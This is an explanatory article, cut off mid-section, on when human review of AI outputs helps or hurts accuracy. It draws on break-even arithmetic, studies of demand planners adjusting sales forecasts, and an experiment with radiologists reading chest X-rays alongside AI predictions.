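# When human correction of AI outputs improves accuracy, and when it adds noise or fatigue

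## What correcting an AI output involves, and the arithmetic of when it helps

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, and changes it where that seems right, before anyone uses it. Radiologists do this with computer readings of scans, and planners do it with sales forecasts. People also do it with food diary apps, which turn a photograph of a meal into a list of foods with weights and nutrients. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own app in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*. The app first records 183 g of whole milk, when the drink was unsweetened almond milk. The two look much the same in a photograph, but the user knows what they drank and changes the entry. The app keeps the weight at 183 g and recalculates the energy and nutrients.

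The *reviewer* is the person who sees an AI output and may accept, change or reject it. A *correction* is any change the reviewer makes, good or bad. *Private information* means relevant facts that the reviewer has and the AI does not, such as what the drinker knew about the milk.

A correction can also make a record worse. The person in the milk example could look at a weight that was right, feel sure that the glass was bigger, and type in 250 g. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Whether it does depends on how often reviewers correct wrong outputs, how often they make right ones wrong, and, as people tend to forget, how accurate the AI was to begin with.

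### Kinds of correction, and how they go wrong

A reviewer who changes 183 g to 250 g is adjusting a number. The adjustment has a direction and a size, so it can be in the right direction but too small or too large.

A reviewer who edits a text or an outline (a boundary drawn on a scan, for instance around an organ that radiotherapy should spare) may improve one part and damage another. Overriding a decision, by contrast, replaces the whole answer with its opposite, as when a judge detains a defendant whose risk score pointed to release.

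A reviewer has to notice an error and then correct it, and studies do not always test both steps. Liu and colleagues gave their 30 participants a card stating what each meal contained, so they had little to detect. Making five corrections still took them 318 seconds on average when they searched a food database by hand, and 251 seconds when they described the change and let the software rebuild the record. Everyone did the manual version first, so practice may explain some of the difference. These averages work out to about 64 and 50 seconds per correction, not counting any time spent looking for errors.

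*Overcorrection* is changing an AI output that was right, and *undercorrection* is accepting one that was wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on people checking AI-suggested data labels, measures overcorrection as a share of the right outputs and undercorrection as a share of the wrong ones. Even a 5% overcorrection rate can therefore add many errors when nearly all the outputs are right.

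Several things raise these rates. *Anchoring* is the pull of a suggested answer on the reviewer's own, so that the reviewer only partly corrects errors. For example, someone who would have written 300 g unprompted writes 220 g after being shown 183 g. *Automation bias* is giving the AI output more weight than its accuracy deserves, and *automation neglect* is giving it less. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for how people weigh an AI prediction against their own information. Detecting either one requires knowing the AI's accuracy as well as the reviewer's behaviour. Someone who accepts 95 of 100 outputs trusts the AI too much if it was right on 80 of the 100, and too little if it was right on 99.

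European law focuses mainly on excess trust in AI. The human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, asks that people overseeing high-risk systems remain aware of what it calls automation bias. It also requires that they be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", but it doesn't warn against doing so too often.

*Reviewer noise* is variation in corrections that is unrelated to the AI's error. Two planners may adjust the same forecast by different amounts, or one planner may adjust it differently on Monday and on Friday. Unlike bias, noise has no consistent direction, so it is hard to see in any single correction.

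All of these definitions assume that somebody knows the right answer. Researchers usually have a *reference standard*, the answer against which they score accuracy, which is often an expert panel's judgment rather than a known truth. Agarwal and colleagues scored chest X-ray readings against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, and they say that this is not a literal ground truth. Liu and colleagues scored their food records against separate food diaries that people had filled in themselves. A reviewer who is right where the reference standard is wrong is scored as having overcorrected.

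### Better than the person, or better than the AI?

*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with AI also does better than the AI alone, which is much harder to achieve.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) re-examines seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. In one study, 21 medical professionals read heart traces with a simulated AI. They were right 59% of the time unaided and 66% of the time after seeing the AI's answers, but the AI alone was right 70% of the time. Comparing the final decisions only with the unaided ones would show a real improvement but miss the four-point shortfall against the AI.

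The pattern extends beyond heart traces. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) find augmentation but no synergy on average across published experiments with generative AI. Similarly, a chess player helped by an engine can easily beat an unaided player without being able to beat the engine itself. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a mapping of chess research, adds that some outcomes have no AI-alone figure. If the outcome is how much a student learns from playing with an engine, researchers can test only for augmentation.

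AI help doesn't always improve a person's decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who misuses AI information that overlaps with what they already know. When the overlap is below one half, AI help always improves the person's decisions. Above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, because the harm from misuse outweighs the benefit of the little new information it provides. This result is theoretical, but something similar happened with the fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). With practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, showing them evidence the AI had gathered, previously the most useful form of help, made no significant difference, and one form of help that included the AI's judgments and confidence lowered their accuracy.

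The right baseline for judging corrections depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If a doctor must make the diagnosis in any case, the sensible baseline is the doctor's unaided accuracy. If the organisation would otherwise use the AI output as it stands, the corrected output has to be more accurate than the AI alone. People skip this second comparison, which takes only a short calculation.

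### When outputs are right or wrong

Take an AI that answers yes or no. Let p be its accuracy, so that its error rate is 1 − p. The reviewer wrongly changes a share o of the right answers (the overcorrection rate) and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. After review, the right answers are those the reviewer left alone plus those the reviewer repaired:

accuracy after review = p × (1 − o) + (1 − p) × r

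Subtracting p gives the change that the reviewer makes, which is (1 − p) × r − p × o. So review helps only if

p × o < (1 − p) × r

or, in words, only if AI accuracy times the overcorrection rate is smaller than the AI error rate times the share of errors repaired. With yes-or-no answers r is simply one minus the undercorrection rate, because changing a wrong yes produces a right no. Where there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, and r is lower than that.

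Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer fixes 60% of an AI's errors and turns 5% of its right answers into wrong ones. In 1,000 outputs from an AI that is 90% accurate, the reviewer fixes 60 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy rises to 91.5%. If the AI is 98% accurate, the same reviewer fixes only 12 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 49 of the 980 right ones, so accuracy falls to 94.3%.

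The reviewer behaved the same way in both cases. This person's break-even point is an AI accuracy of r / (r + o), or 92.3%, above which their review lowers accuracy. In the second case, even a reviewer who fixed all 20 mistakes would lower accuracy, because they would still spoil 49 right answers. To break even there with a repair rate of 60%, the reviewer would have to lower the overcorrection rate to about 1.2%.

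Equivalently, for correction to improve accuracy on yes-or-no answers, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. This can be checked by looking only at the answers the reviewer changed. In the illustration, 57% of the overrides are right with the weaker AI and 20% with the stronger one. Campagner and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the AI is more accurate than the person and any answer they agree on becomes the final one. The pair then achieves synergy exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree and the person's answer is used.

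Published counts from two studies allow the same calculation for real clinicians. In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists worked with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They corrected about 66% of its errors, more than the imaginary reviewer did, but they were also wrong on about 20% of the cases it had got right, so their final accuracy was 77%. In a study of colorectal endoscopy, 21 endoscopists judged video clips with a real AI tool that was right 73% of the time. They corrected only about 42% of its errors, but they were wrong on just 5.5% of the clips it had got right, and their final accuracy was 80%.

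So the endoscopists missed more of the AI's mistakes but still had a clear net gain in accuracy. At these rates, the radiologists would have broken even with an AI that was about 77% accurate, and the endoscopists with one that was about 88% accurate. The tasks and AI systems differed, so these figures don't rank the two professions. These clinicians also made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may well anchor on it, and would then probably make fewer changes of both kinds.

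### When outputs are numbers

If the true value is 100, a forecast of 105 is only slightly wrong, but counting right and wrong answers ignores the size of the error. The usual measure for numerical outputs is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the outputs and the true values. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 10 counts as much as four errors of 5.

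Let e be the AI's error on some output. Suppose the reviewer has enough private information to remove a share b of it, and also adds some reviewer noise n. The noise averages zero, has variance s², and is independent of the AI's error. What remains after the correction is

(1 − b) × e + n

Squaring this gives a term in e², a term in n² and a cross term, 2 × (1 − b) × e × n. The cross term averages out to zero, because the noise is as likely to add to the remaining error as to offset it. That leaves

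new mean squared error = (1 − b)² × old mean squared error + s²

Review helps when s² is smaller than b × (2 − b) times the old mean squared error.

As another made-up example, let b be 0.3 and s be 5. Correction lowers a mean squared error of 100 to 0.49 × 100 + 25, which is 74, but raises one of 25 to 0.49 × 25 + 25, which is 37.25. The break-even point is a mean squared error of about 49, or a typical miss of 7 units. The benefit shrinks as the AI improves because it is a share of the AI's error. The reviewer's noise stays the same size, so even a perfect AI's figures would typically be off by 5 after review.

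When the AI is already accurate, making a reviewer more consistent helps more than encouraging bolder corrections. For the better AI, which has a mean squared error of 25, raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 with the noise unchanged lowers the error after review from 37.25 to 31.25, which is still worse than leaving the AI's output alone. Halving the noise to 2.5 while keeping b at 0.3 lowers it to 18.5, which is better than the AI alone. Averaging two of the original reviewers, if their noise is independent, gives 24.75, about the same as the AI alone, but takes twice the labour.

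Neither formula exactly fits edited texts or outlines. Evaluators can grade a text as a whole or sentence by sentence, and they can measure how far an outline lies from the reference outline. Correction still helps only if the reviewer removes more error than they add.

### What happens as the AI improves

Both conditions imply that a reviewer who improves an AI's output can start making it worse simply because the AI got better. Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, comes closest to a direct observation of this. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some alone and some with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results out of 7. On the analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people using them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored about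 5 to 6 alone, but people using them also scored about 4.3.

Lack of incentive doesn't obviously explain the lost quality, since pay doubled for any grade of 5 or more, and submitting the best models' answers unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. But participants were working with a chatbot rather than checking a finished draft, so some of the loss may have come from what they asked for rather than from changes they made afterwards. The experiment is consistent with the arithmetic but doesn't isolate correction as the cause.

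The arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with the 98% accurate AI, the reviewer spoiled 49 correct answers and repaired 12 wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile if each repaired error mattered more than about four times as much as each spoiled answer, as might be true when the repaired error is a missed tumour and the spoiled answer leads to a needless second scan. The formula for numerical outputs assumes noise that averages zero. If the AI's errors average zero and the reviewer habitually adds 3 units, that habit alone adds 9 to the mean squared error. Neither formula includes the reviewer's time.

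The most doubtful assumption is that r, o, b and s stay constant as the AI changes. A sensible reviewer who learned that the AI had improved would intervene less, so o would fall. There are reasons to expect r to fall too. *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology site In-Mind, reports research in which people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so they can miss a larger share of errors when there are fewer to find. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

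Evidence on o is thinner. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people made more unnecessary corrections to a competent robot than to a clumsy one (an average rate of 0.098 versus 0.020) and missed fewer necessary ones (0.028 versus 0.113). Both results run against the idea that people relax as the machine improves, but a competent robot also gives people fewer failures to miss and more good moves to interrupt. Rates counted over all moves would therefore shift this way even if people's habits stayed the same.

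*Selective review* means sending some outputs to a reviewer and using the rest unreviewed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses *opportunity* for the set of outputs on which the person would be right and the AI wrong, and *risk* for the set on which the person would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The break-even condition applies to the batch that reaches the reviewer, which can be much less accurate than the AI is overall. In the earlier example, the reviewer lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 94.3%. If the same reviewer saw only 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and those 100 contained all 20 errors, the reviewer would spoil 4 right answers and repair 12 wrong ones, raising overall accuracy to 98.8%. Sorting is less precise in practice, and any error left among the other 900 outputs goes uncorrected.

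## Demand planners adjusting sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods need a sales forecast for every product, with a separate one for each size. Software produces a first forecast from past sales. Demand planners, who are responsible for the forecasts, then change some of them, often in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production. They may know about a promotion or a lost customer that the software has no record of. When the actual sales come in some weeks later, a company that has kept both forecasts can see which was closer.

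Sales are a firmer reference standard than an expert panel's opinion, but they also have flaws. When a shop runs out of soup, its sales understate demand. Managers may also act on a forecast and change the outcome. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harms forecasts can cause, gives the example of a marketing team that responds to a low forecast with a plan to raise sales.

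Much of the software in this research uses simple statistics that few people today would call AI, but planners still face the same choice of accepting a forecast or changing it.

### Forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is the error before a planner's change minus the error after it, so a positive figure means the change helped. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 400 packs, the planner raises this to 460, and the company sells 450. The error falls from 50 to 10, and the value added is 40 packs. The next month the software again forecasts 400, the planner raises it to 430, and the company sells 390. The error rises from 10 to 40, and the value added is −30. Over the two months, the planner's changes reduced the error by an average of 5 packs a month.

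This compares planners' adjusted forecasts with the software's own forecasts. Companies rarely record what a planner would have forecast without the software, so their records usually can't establish whether the software helps the planner.

The calculation also needs both the original forecast and the planner's adjusted one, so a company that stores only the final forecast can't do it. The system proposed in *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, therefore stores every version. Comparing planners takes more care, because companies may give the difficult products to particular people. If the best planner gets the hardest products, their figures may look the worst.

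### Four companies, 60,000 forecasts

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the matching sales figures from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. On average, planners' adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

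*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind that article, reports that planners changed 92% of the forecasts at the food company, 63% at the pharmaceutical company and 61% at the household products company. In the retailer's two product groups, they changed 14% and 8%. Most of the data came from the retailer, so the overall share was only 19%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a plain-language account of the project, reports that the retailer's four forecasters had to produce over 26,000 forecasts each week. That left them little time to adjust more.

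The software used simple methods such as variants of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. The table shows the average error of the forecasts before and after planners changed them. Each error is a percentage of actual sales, and the averages leave out the most extreme 2% of cases.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Software's error | Error after the change | Value added (points) |
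|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | −10.5 |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | +20.3 |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | −32.8 |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | +12.4 |

At the manufacturers, the large gain from lowering forecasts and the loss from raising them nearly cancelled out, leaving an average gain of 3.6 points. A ban on upward changes would have increased this to about 9 points across all the forecasts the planners changed. Fildes and Goodwin give a figure of over 20 points, but that is the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.

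Percentage errors exaggerate the harm from upward changes. A forecast can't fall below zero, so one that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by 300% or more. The median error, which a few huge misses hardly affect, fell at the manufacturers from 20.2% to 17.6% when planners raised forecasts and from 20.7% to 15.7% when they lowered them. So raising a forecast often helped a little, and a minority of very bad increases probably caused most of the harm. Lowering forecasts still improved accuracy more on both measures.

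The retailer's results have a different explanation, at least in part. Its forecasters often gave as their forecast an estimate of the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe. When their upward changes were scored as sales predictions, 83% were too large or in the wrong direction. The researchers accept that this scoring was unfair, but point out that nobody at the retailer had defined what the number meant, so other managers could easily misread it.

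Other planners also confuse forecasting sales with deciding how much to stock. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) ran an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more likely to forecast too high during promotions when they had seen a high target for keeping products in stock. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which stock targets influenced forecasts even though participants were told to predict the most likely sales and were paid for accuracy.

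The retailer's software forecasts were also easy to improve on. Repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the planners'. At the manufacturers, the forecasts that planners had raised were about as inaccurate as repeating the previous month's sales (39.6% error against 39.8%).

### Why small changes and upward changes do worse

If the software forecasts 500 and sales turn out to be 600, any adjusted forecast between 500 and 700 is more accurate than the original. A change in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the size needed, while a change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast less accurate.

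Fildes and colleagues checked how often planners at the manufacturers changed forecasts in the right direction. Among upward changes, the smaller half were in the right direction 55% of the time, little better than chance, and the larger half 74% of the time. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%.

Many small adjustments seem to have had no real information behind them. Fildes and Goodwin, who sat in on review meetings, thought planners sometimes changed a number just to show they were doing their job. Others were hedging because they had heard about an event but didn't trust the news. People also easily find explanations for every rise and fall in a sales graph, including the random ones. In a laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor, cited in the working paper, participants kept making harmful adjustments even though the screen showed them that this was costing them money.

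Fatigue may also affect which forecasts people adjust. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. A consultant told the researchers that people in such meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts, then accept later ones with little scrutiny as they tire. This is only an anecdote, but if it's right, a product's place on the agenda affects whether its forecast changes, which is a form of reviewer noise.

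Planners tend to make large changes to a forecast only when they have good evidence, because senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong. The evidence for a large cut is probably even better, because the planner has to disappoint colleagues in sales and marketing, who tend to be enthusiastic about their products. For example, a planner who halves a forecast may well know that a big customer has left.

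Upward changes suffer from optimism, more in their size than in the choice of products. Where the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the software's figure had typically been 9.8% too low, so they were right to raise it. But they raised it by about twice as much as they should have, which typically left it 9.4% too high. Their downward changes were close to ideal, taking forecasts from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

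Bad timing can't explain many of the planners' mistakes. If they had foreseen real increases in sales but expected them a month early, few of their changes in the month after a mistake should have been in the wrong direction. But 33% of those changes were, including 43% of the upward ones.

Some successful adjustments may have owed little to private information. The largest gains came when planners moved a forecast in the same direction as the latest change in sales. These adjustments cut the median error by 6.1 points after a rise and by 12.1 points after a fall. Exponential smoothing reacts to such changes gradually, so the planners may partly have been compensating for the software's delayed response.

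### The 2025 reanalysis, and removing bias from corrections

Four companies are a small sample. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes reduced error and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes typically improved it, particularly when large.

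Results differed widely between the six datasets behind the average. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy and 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias. These appear to be shares of products. If so, review helped most products in some datasets and harmed most in others, so a company can't assume the overall result applies to its own planners.

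Counting how many products' forecasts got better or worse also leaves out the size of each change. A planner who makes six forecasts slightly worse and four much better can still add value overall. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), an article for practitioners, reports that small adjustments had smaller effects on forecast performance.

The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. Such an error may be pure chance, in which case it's no reason to change the next forecast.

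Planners can still have useful knowledge. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, describes an older study of five companies by Blattberg and Hoch, in which managers' forecasts explained an average of 25% of the variation that statistical models had missed. Blattberg and Hoch combined the two forecasts with a formula instead of leaving managers to adjust the model's number. Planners who make the adjustments themselves may lose some of the benefit of what they know.

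Statistical debiasing is meant to recover part of that loss. In its simplest form, a company compares a planner's past forecasts with actual sales, estimates the consistent part of the error, and subtracts it from new forecasts. For example, if a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, the company halves the next one, so a forecast raised from 500 to 600 becomes 550. Fildes and colleagues found that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts in their data.

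How much debiasing can help depends on how predictable the planner's errors are. In the 2006 working paper, Fildes and colleagues found that the size of a raised forecast alone explained 45% of the variation in the remaining error in one of the retailer's product groups, but only 2.5% at the pharmaceutical company. Debiasing would have done almost nothing for the pharmaceutical planners, whose errors were mostly inconsistent. At the retailer it would have removed a lot of error, but also some of the safety margin that the forecasters had added on purpose. Planners who learn that the company halves every increase may also start doubling their increases.

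### When the software uses machine learning

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, tested a more capable system combining a neural network with a standard statistical method for time series. It forecast online sales in China of 1,888 products from a multinational consumer goods company. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three arrangements for 50 weeks. The software worked alone on 873 products. On another 746, forecasters could intervene at the two main steps of a six-step process, such as weighing the supplier's forecast against the customer's. On the remaining 269, they could intervene at all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience and didn't know the study's purpose.

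The table gives the average error in the final week, after allowing for price and other differences between products. "New" products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Products and forecast horizon | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
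| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

Human involvement helped most with forecasts for established products 13 weeks ahead, where involvement at all six steps halved the error. At two weeks, moderate involvement improved forecasts for established products, but full involvement eliminated that gain. For new products, full involvement more than doubled the error at both horizons, while the differences between moderate involvement and none were not statistically significant.

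Revilla and colleagues argue that experienced people know how an established product behaves over its life, and that they pay less attention to recent random swings when they look further ahead. New products offer little history to learn from, so people tend to see patterns that aren't there. The software's 13-week forecasts also had more error for people to remove for established products than for new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because at two weeks the software's error was larger for new products and people still made those forecasts worse.

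These results suggest that people can sometimes improve on machine learning. They also fit the 2009 study better than they first seem to, because that study covered only forecasts one week or one month ahead, and people's contribution was least reliable at short horizons in China too.

The experiment's results come from a single week in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand may have been unusual. The researchers also treat a lower score as better, but part of their description of the 13-week measure suggests a ratio of forecast to actual sales. On a ratio, the perfect score would be 1, and 0.78 would not clearly be better than 1.05. The two-week results are easier to trust because they use an ordinary percentage error.

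Field data on planners working with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Some researchers are trying to automate planners' adjustments. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on a language model revises the statistical forecast, choosing from a limited set of actions and supporting each one with evidence. If such agents can read the promotion calendar and the sales team's notes, planners will have less information that the agents lack. Further changes by planners would then improve the forecast less, unless they knew something nobody had written down.

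### Adding what the software lacks, instead of averaging

Planners who have private information can still use it badly. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to make their own forecast and then take a weighted average of it and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information that the algorithm lacks.

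To see what goes wrong, let A be the algorithm's forecast. The planner's own forecast has two parts: K, an estimate from information that the algorithm also has, such as past sales, and P, the effect of the private information. If the planner gives their own forecast a weight of w, the final number is

A + w × (K − A) + w × P

If the algorithm handles the shared information better than the planner does, the best forecast would be A + P, the algorithm's forecast plus the full adjustment for the planner's private information. Averaging the two forecasts, with weight w on the planner's, includes only a share w of that adjustment, along with the same share of the error from the planner's misreading of the sales history.

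Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 1,000. The planner looks at the same history, overreacts to a recent dip, and estimates ordinary sales at 900. The planner also knows that a promotion will add 200, so they forecast 1,100. An equal average of the two forecasts is 1,050. If sales turn out to be 1,200, the algorithm's forecast is off by 200 and the average is off by 150, but adding 200 for the promotion to the algorithm's forecast gives exactly the right number.

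In another month, with no promotion, sales turn out to be 1,000. The algorithm's forecast is exactly right, but the planner's own is 900, so the average is 950. Averaging gives the algorithm too much weight in the first month and too little in the second, so telling this planner to trust it more, or less, would improve one month's forecast and worsen the other's.

In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average those predictions with their own, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, cut error by 25%. In a further experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information cut error by 34%.

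*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used, instead of asking for a complete forecast. In the example, the planner would answer "plus 200" in the first month and "zero" in the second. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. A planner who estimates only the promotion can't add noise to the forecast of ordinary sales. But the promotion estimate can still be too optimistic, so a company might also need to correct for that bias.

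Showing planners more of the software's workings has had mixed results. Feddersen gave online participants real Walmart sales data and forecasts from a model that added together a trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and special events. Seeing these components separately reduced the number of harmful adjustments and made adjustments less variable. But when participants could adjust each component, their adjustments varied widely and did more harm than in any other version. Participants most liked the version that showed no components.

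## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually has the patient's clinical history, including temperature, pulse, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. This history can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

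An AI that analyses only the image lacks all of this, so the history is private information, like a planner's knowledge of a promotion. But it is easier to study because researchers can choose who sees it. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 227 professional radiologists in an experiment they first reported in 2023, in a paper last revised in August 2026.

### How the experiment worked

The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It gives the probability that each of 14 common findings is present. The radiologists entered their own probabilities with a slider and stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. A correction here is the difference between the AI's displayed probability and the radiologist's, since the radiologists didn't edit the AI's figure directly.

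The radiologists saw each X-ray on its own, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The 324 cases came from past patients of Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 were on staff at VinMec, a healthcare group in Vietnam.

Every radiologist worked under all four conditions. Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing a group who saw the predictions with a group who didn't would have required a very large number of them. A group of 159 each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 per condition, and never saw a patient twice. The Vietnamese group read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

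The two-week breaks between sessions were meant to let radiologists forget what they had seen, and this seems to have worked. Their assessments moved towards an AI prediction that was on the screen, but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

To set the reference standard, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, used the image and history of all 324 patients to estimate the probability of each finding. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average of these probabilities was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

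### Clinical history helped, but AI predictions didn't

The table shows the average results for the X-ray alone and how they changed when radiologists also saw the AI's predictions or the history. Distances are in percentage points, so if the specialists judged a finding present and the radiologist entered 80%, the distance is 20.

| Measure | X-ray alone | Change with AI predictions | Change with clinical history |
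|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Distance from the specialists' answer | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Reading time | 154 seconds | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists' answers moved 4 points towards the AI's predictions but got no closer to the specialists' answers, since the 0.3-point change is well within the range of chance. The patient's history brought them 0.9 points closer, a small but statistically significant improvement of 4%. The AI also made the radiologists slightly slower.

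Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction would have reached 88%, so the radiologists' readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Radiologists using the AI could in principle have achieved synergy, but in practice they achieved neither synergy nor augmentation.

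The average effect was close to zero because gains on some cases nearly cancelled out losses on others. Seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the specialists' when the predicted probability was close to zero, but took them further away and led to more wrong recommendations when it was middling. Predictions between 60% and 80% also seemed to help, but too few cases fell in that range to be sure.

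AI also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure without it, and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This comparison is less trustworthy, because a radiologist who put the probability of an absent finding at 2% has almost no room to improve, so their second estimate will tend to be higher with or without AI.

### Combining the AI's evidence with one's own

Extra information shouldn't make a perfectly rational person less accurate on average, because they can ignore it if it's useless. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who uses Bayes' rule to combine all the evidence correctly.

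The rule is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The odds that a patient has it are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 120 of the 200 patients with pneumonia (60%) and 160 of the 800 without it (20%). The shadow is three times as common with pneumonia, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 3, from 0.25 to 0.75. Odds of 0.75 are equivalent to a probability of 43%, which matches the share of patients with the shadow who have pneumonia (120 of 280).

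Now suppose the AI detects a second sign that the radiologist can't see. This sign is also three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, and it has no connection with the shadow. The odds triple again, to 2.25, and the probability of pneumonia rises to 69%.

The researchers' model allows people to give either piece of evidence too much or too little weight. It uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

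log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The radiologist's own odds are those they would have given without AI. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which the evidence should multiply those odds, which is 3 in the example. An ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

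Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone can't make AI advice harmful on average, as long as people give their own evidence its full weight. If the radiologist in the example gives the AI's evidence a quarter of its proper weight (b = 1/4), their estimate rises from 43% to about 50%, when the correct estimate is 69%. The change is too small, but it is in the right direction and can't overshoot, so whenever it changes the radiologist's decision, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would have made the same change.

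Neglect could therefore explain why AI helped less than it should have, but not why uncertain predictions made the radiologists worse.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray. Suppose the AI has detected only the faint shadow that the radiologist saw, and its prediction is also 43%. The radiologist has learned nothing new, so the estimate should stay at 43%. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will triple the odds again, arrive at 69%, and conclude that pneumonia is more likely than not.

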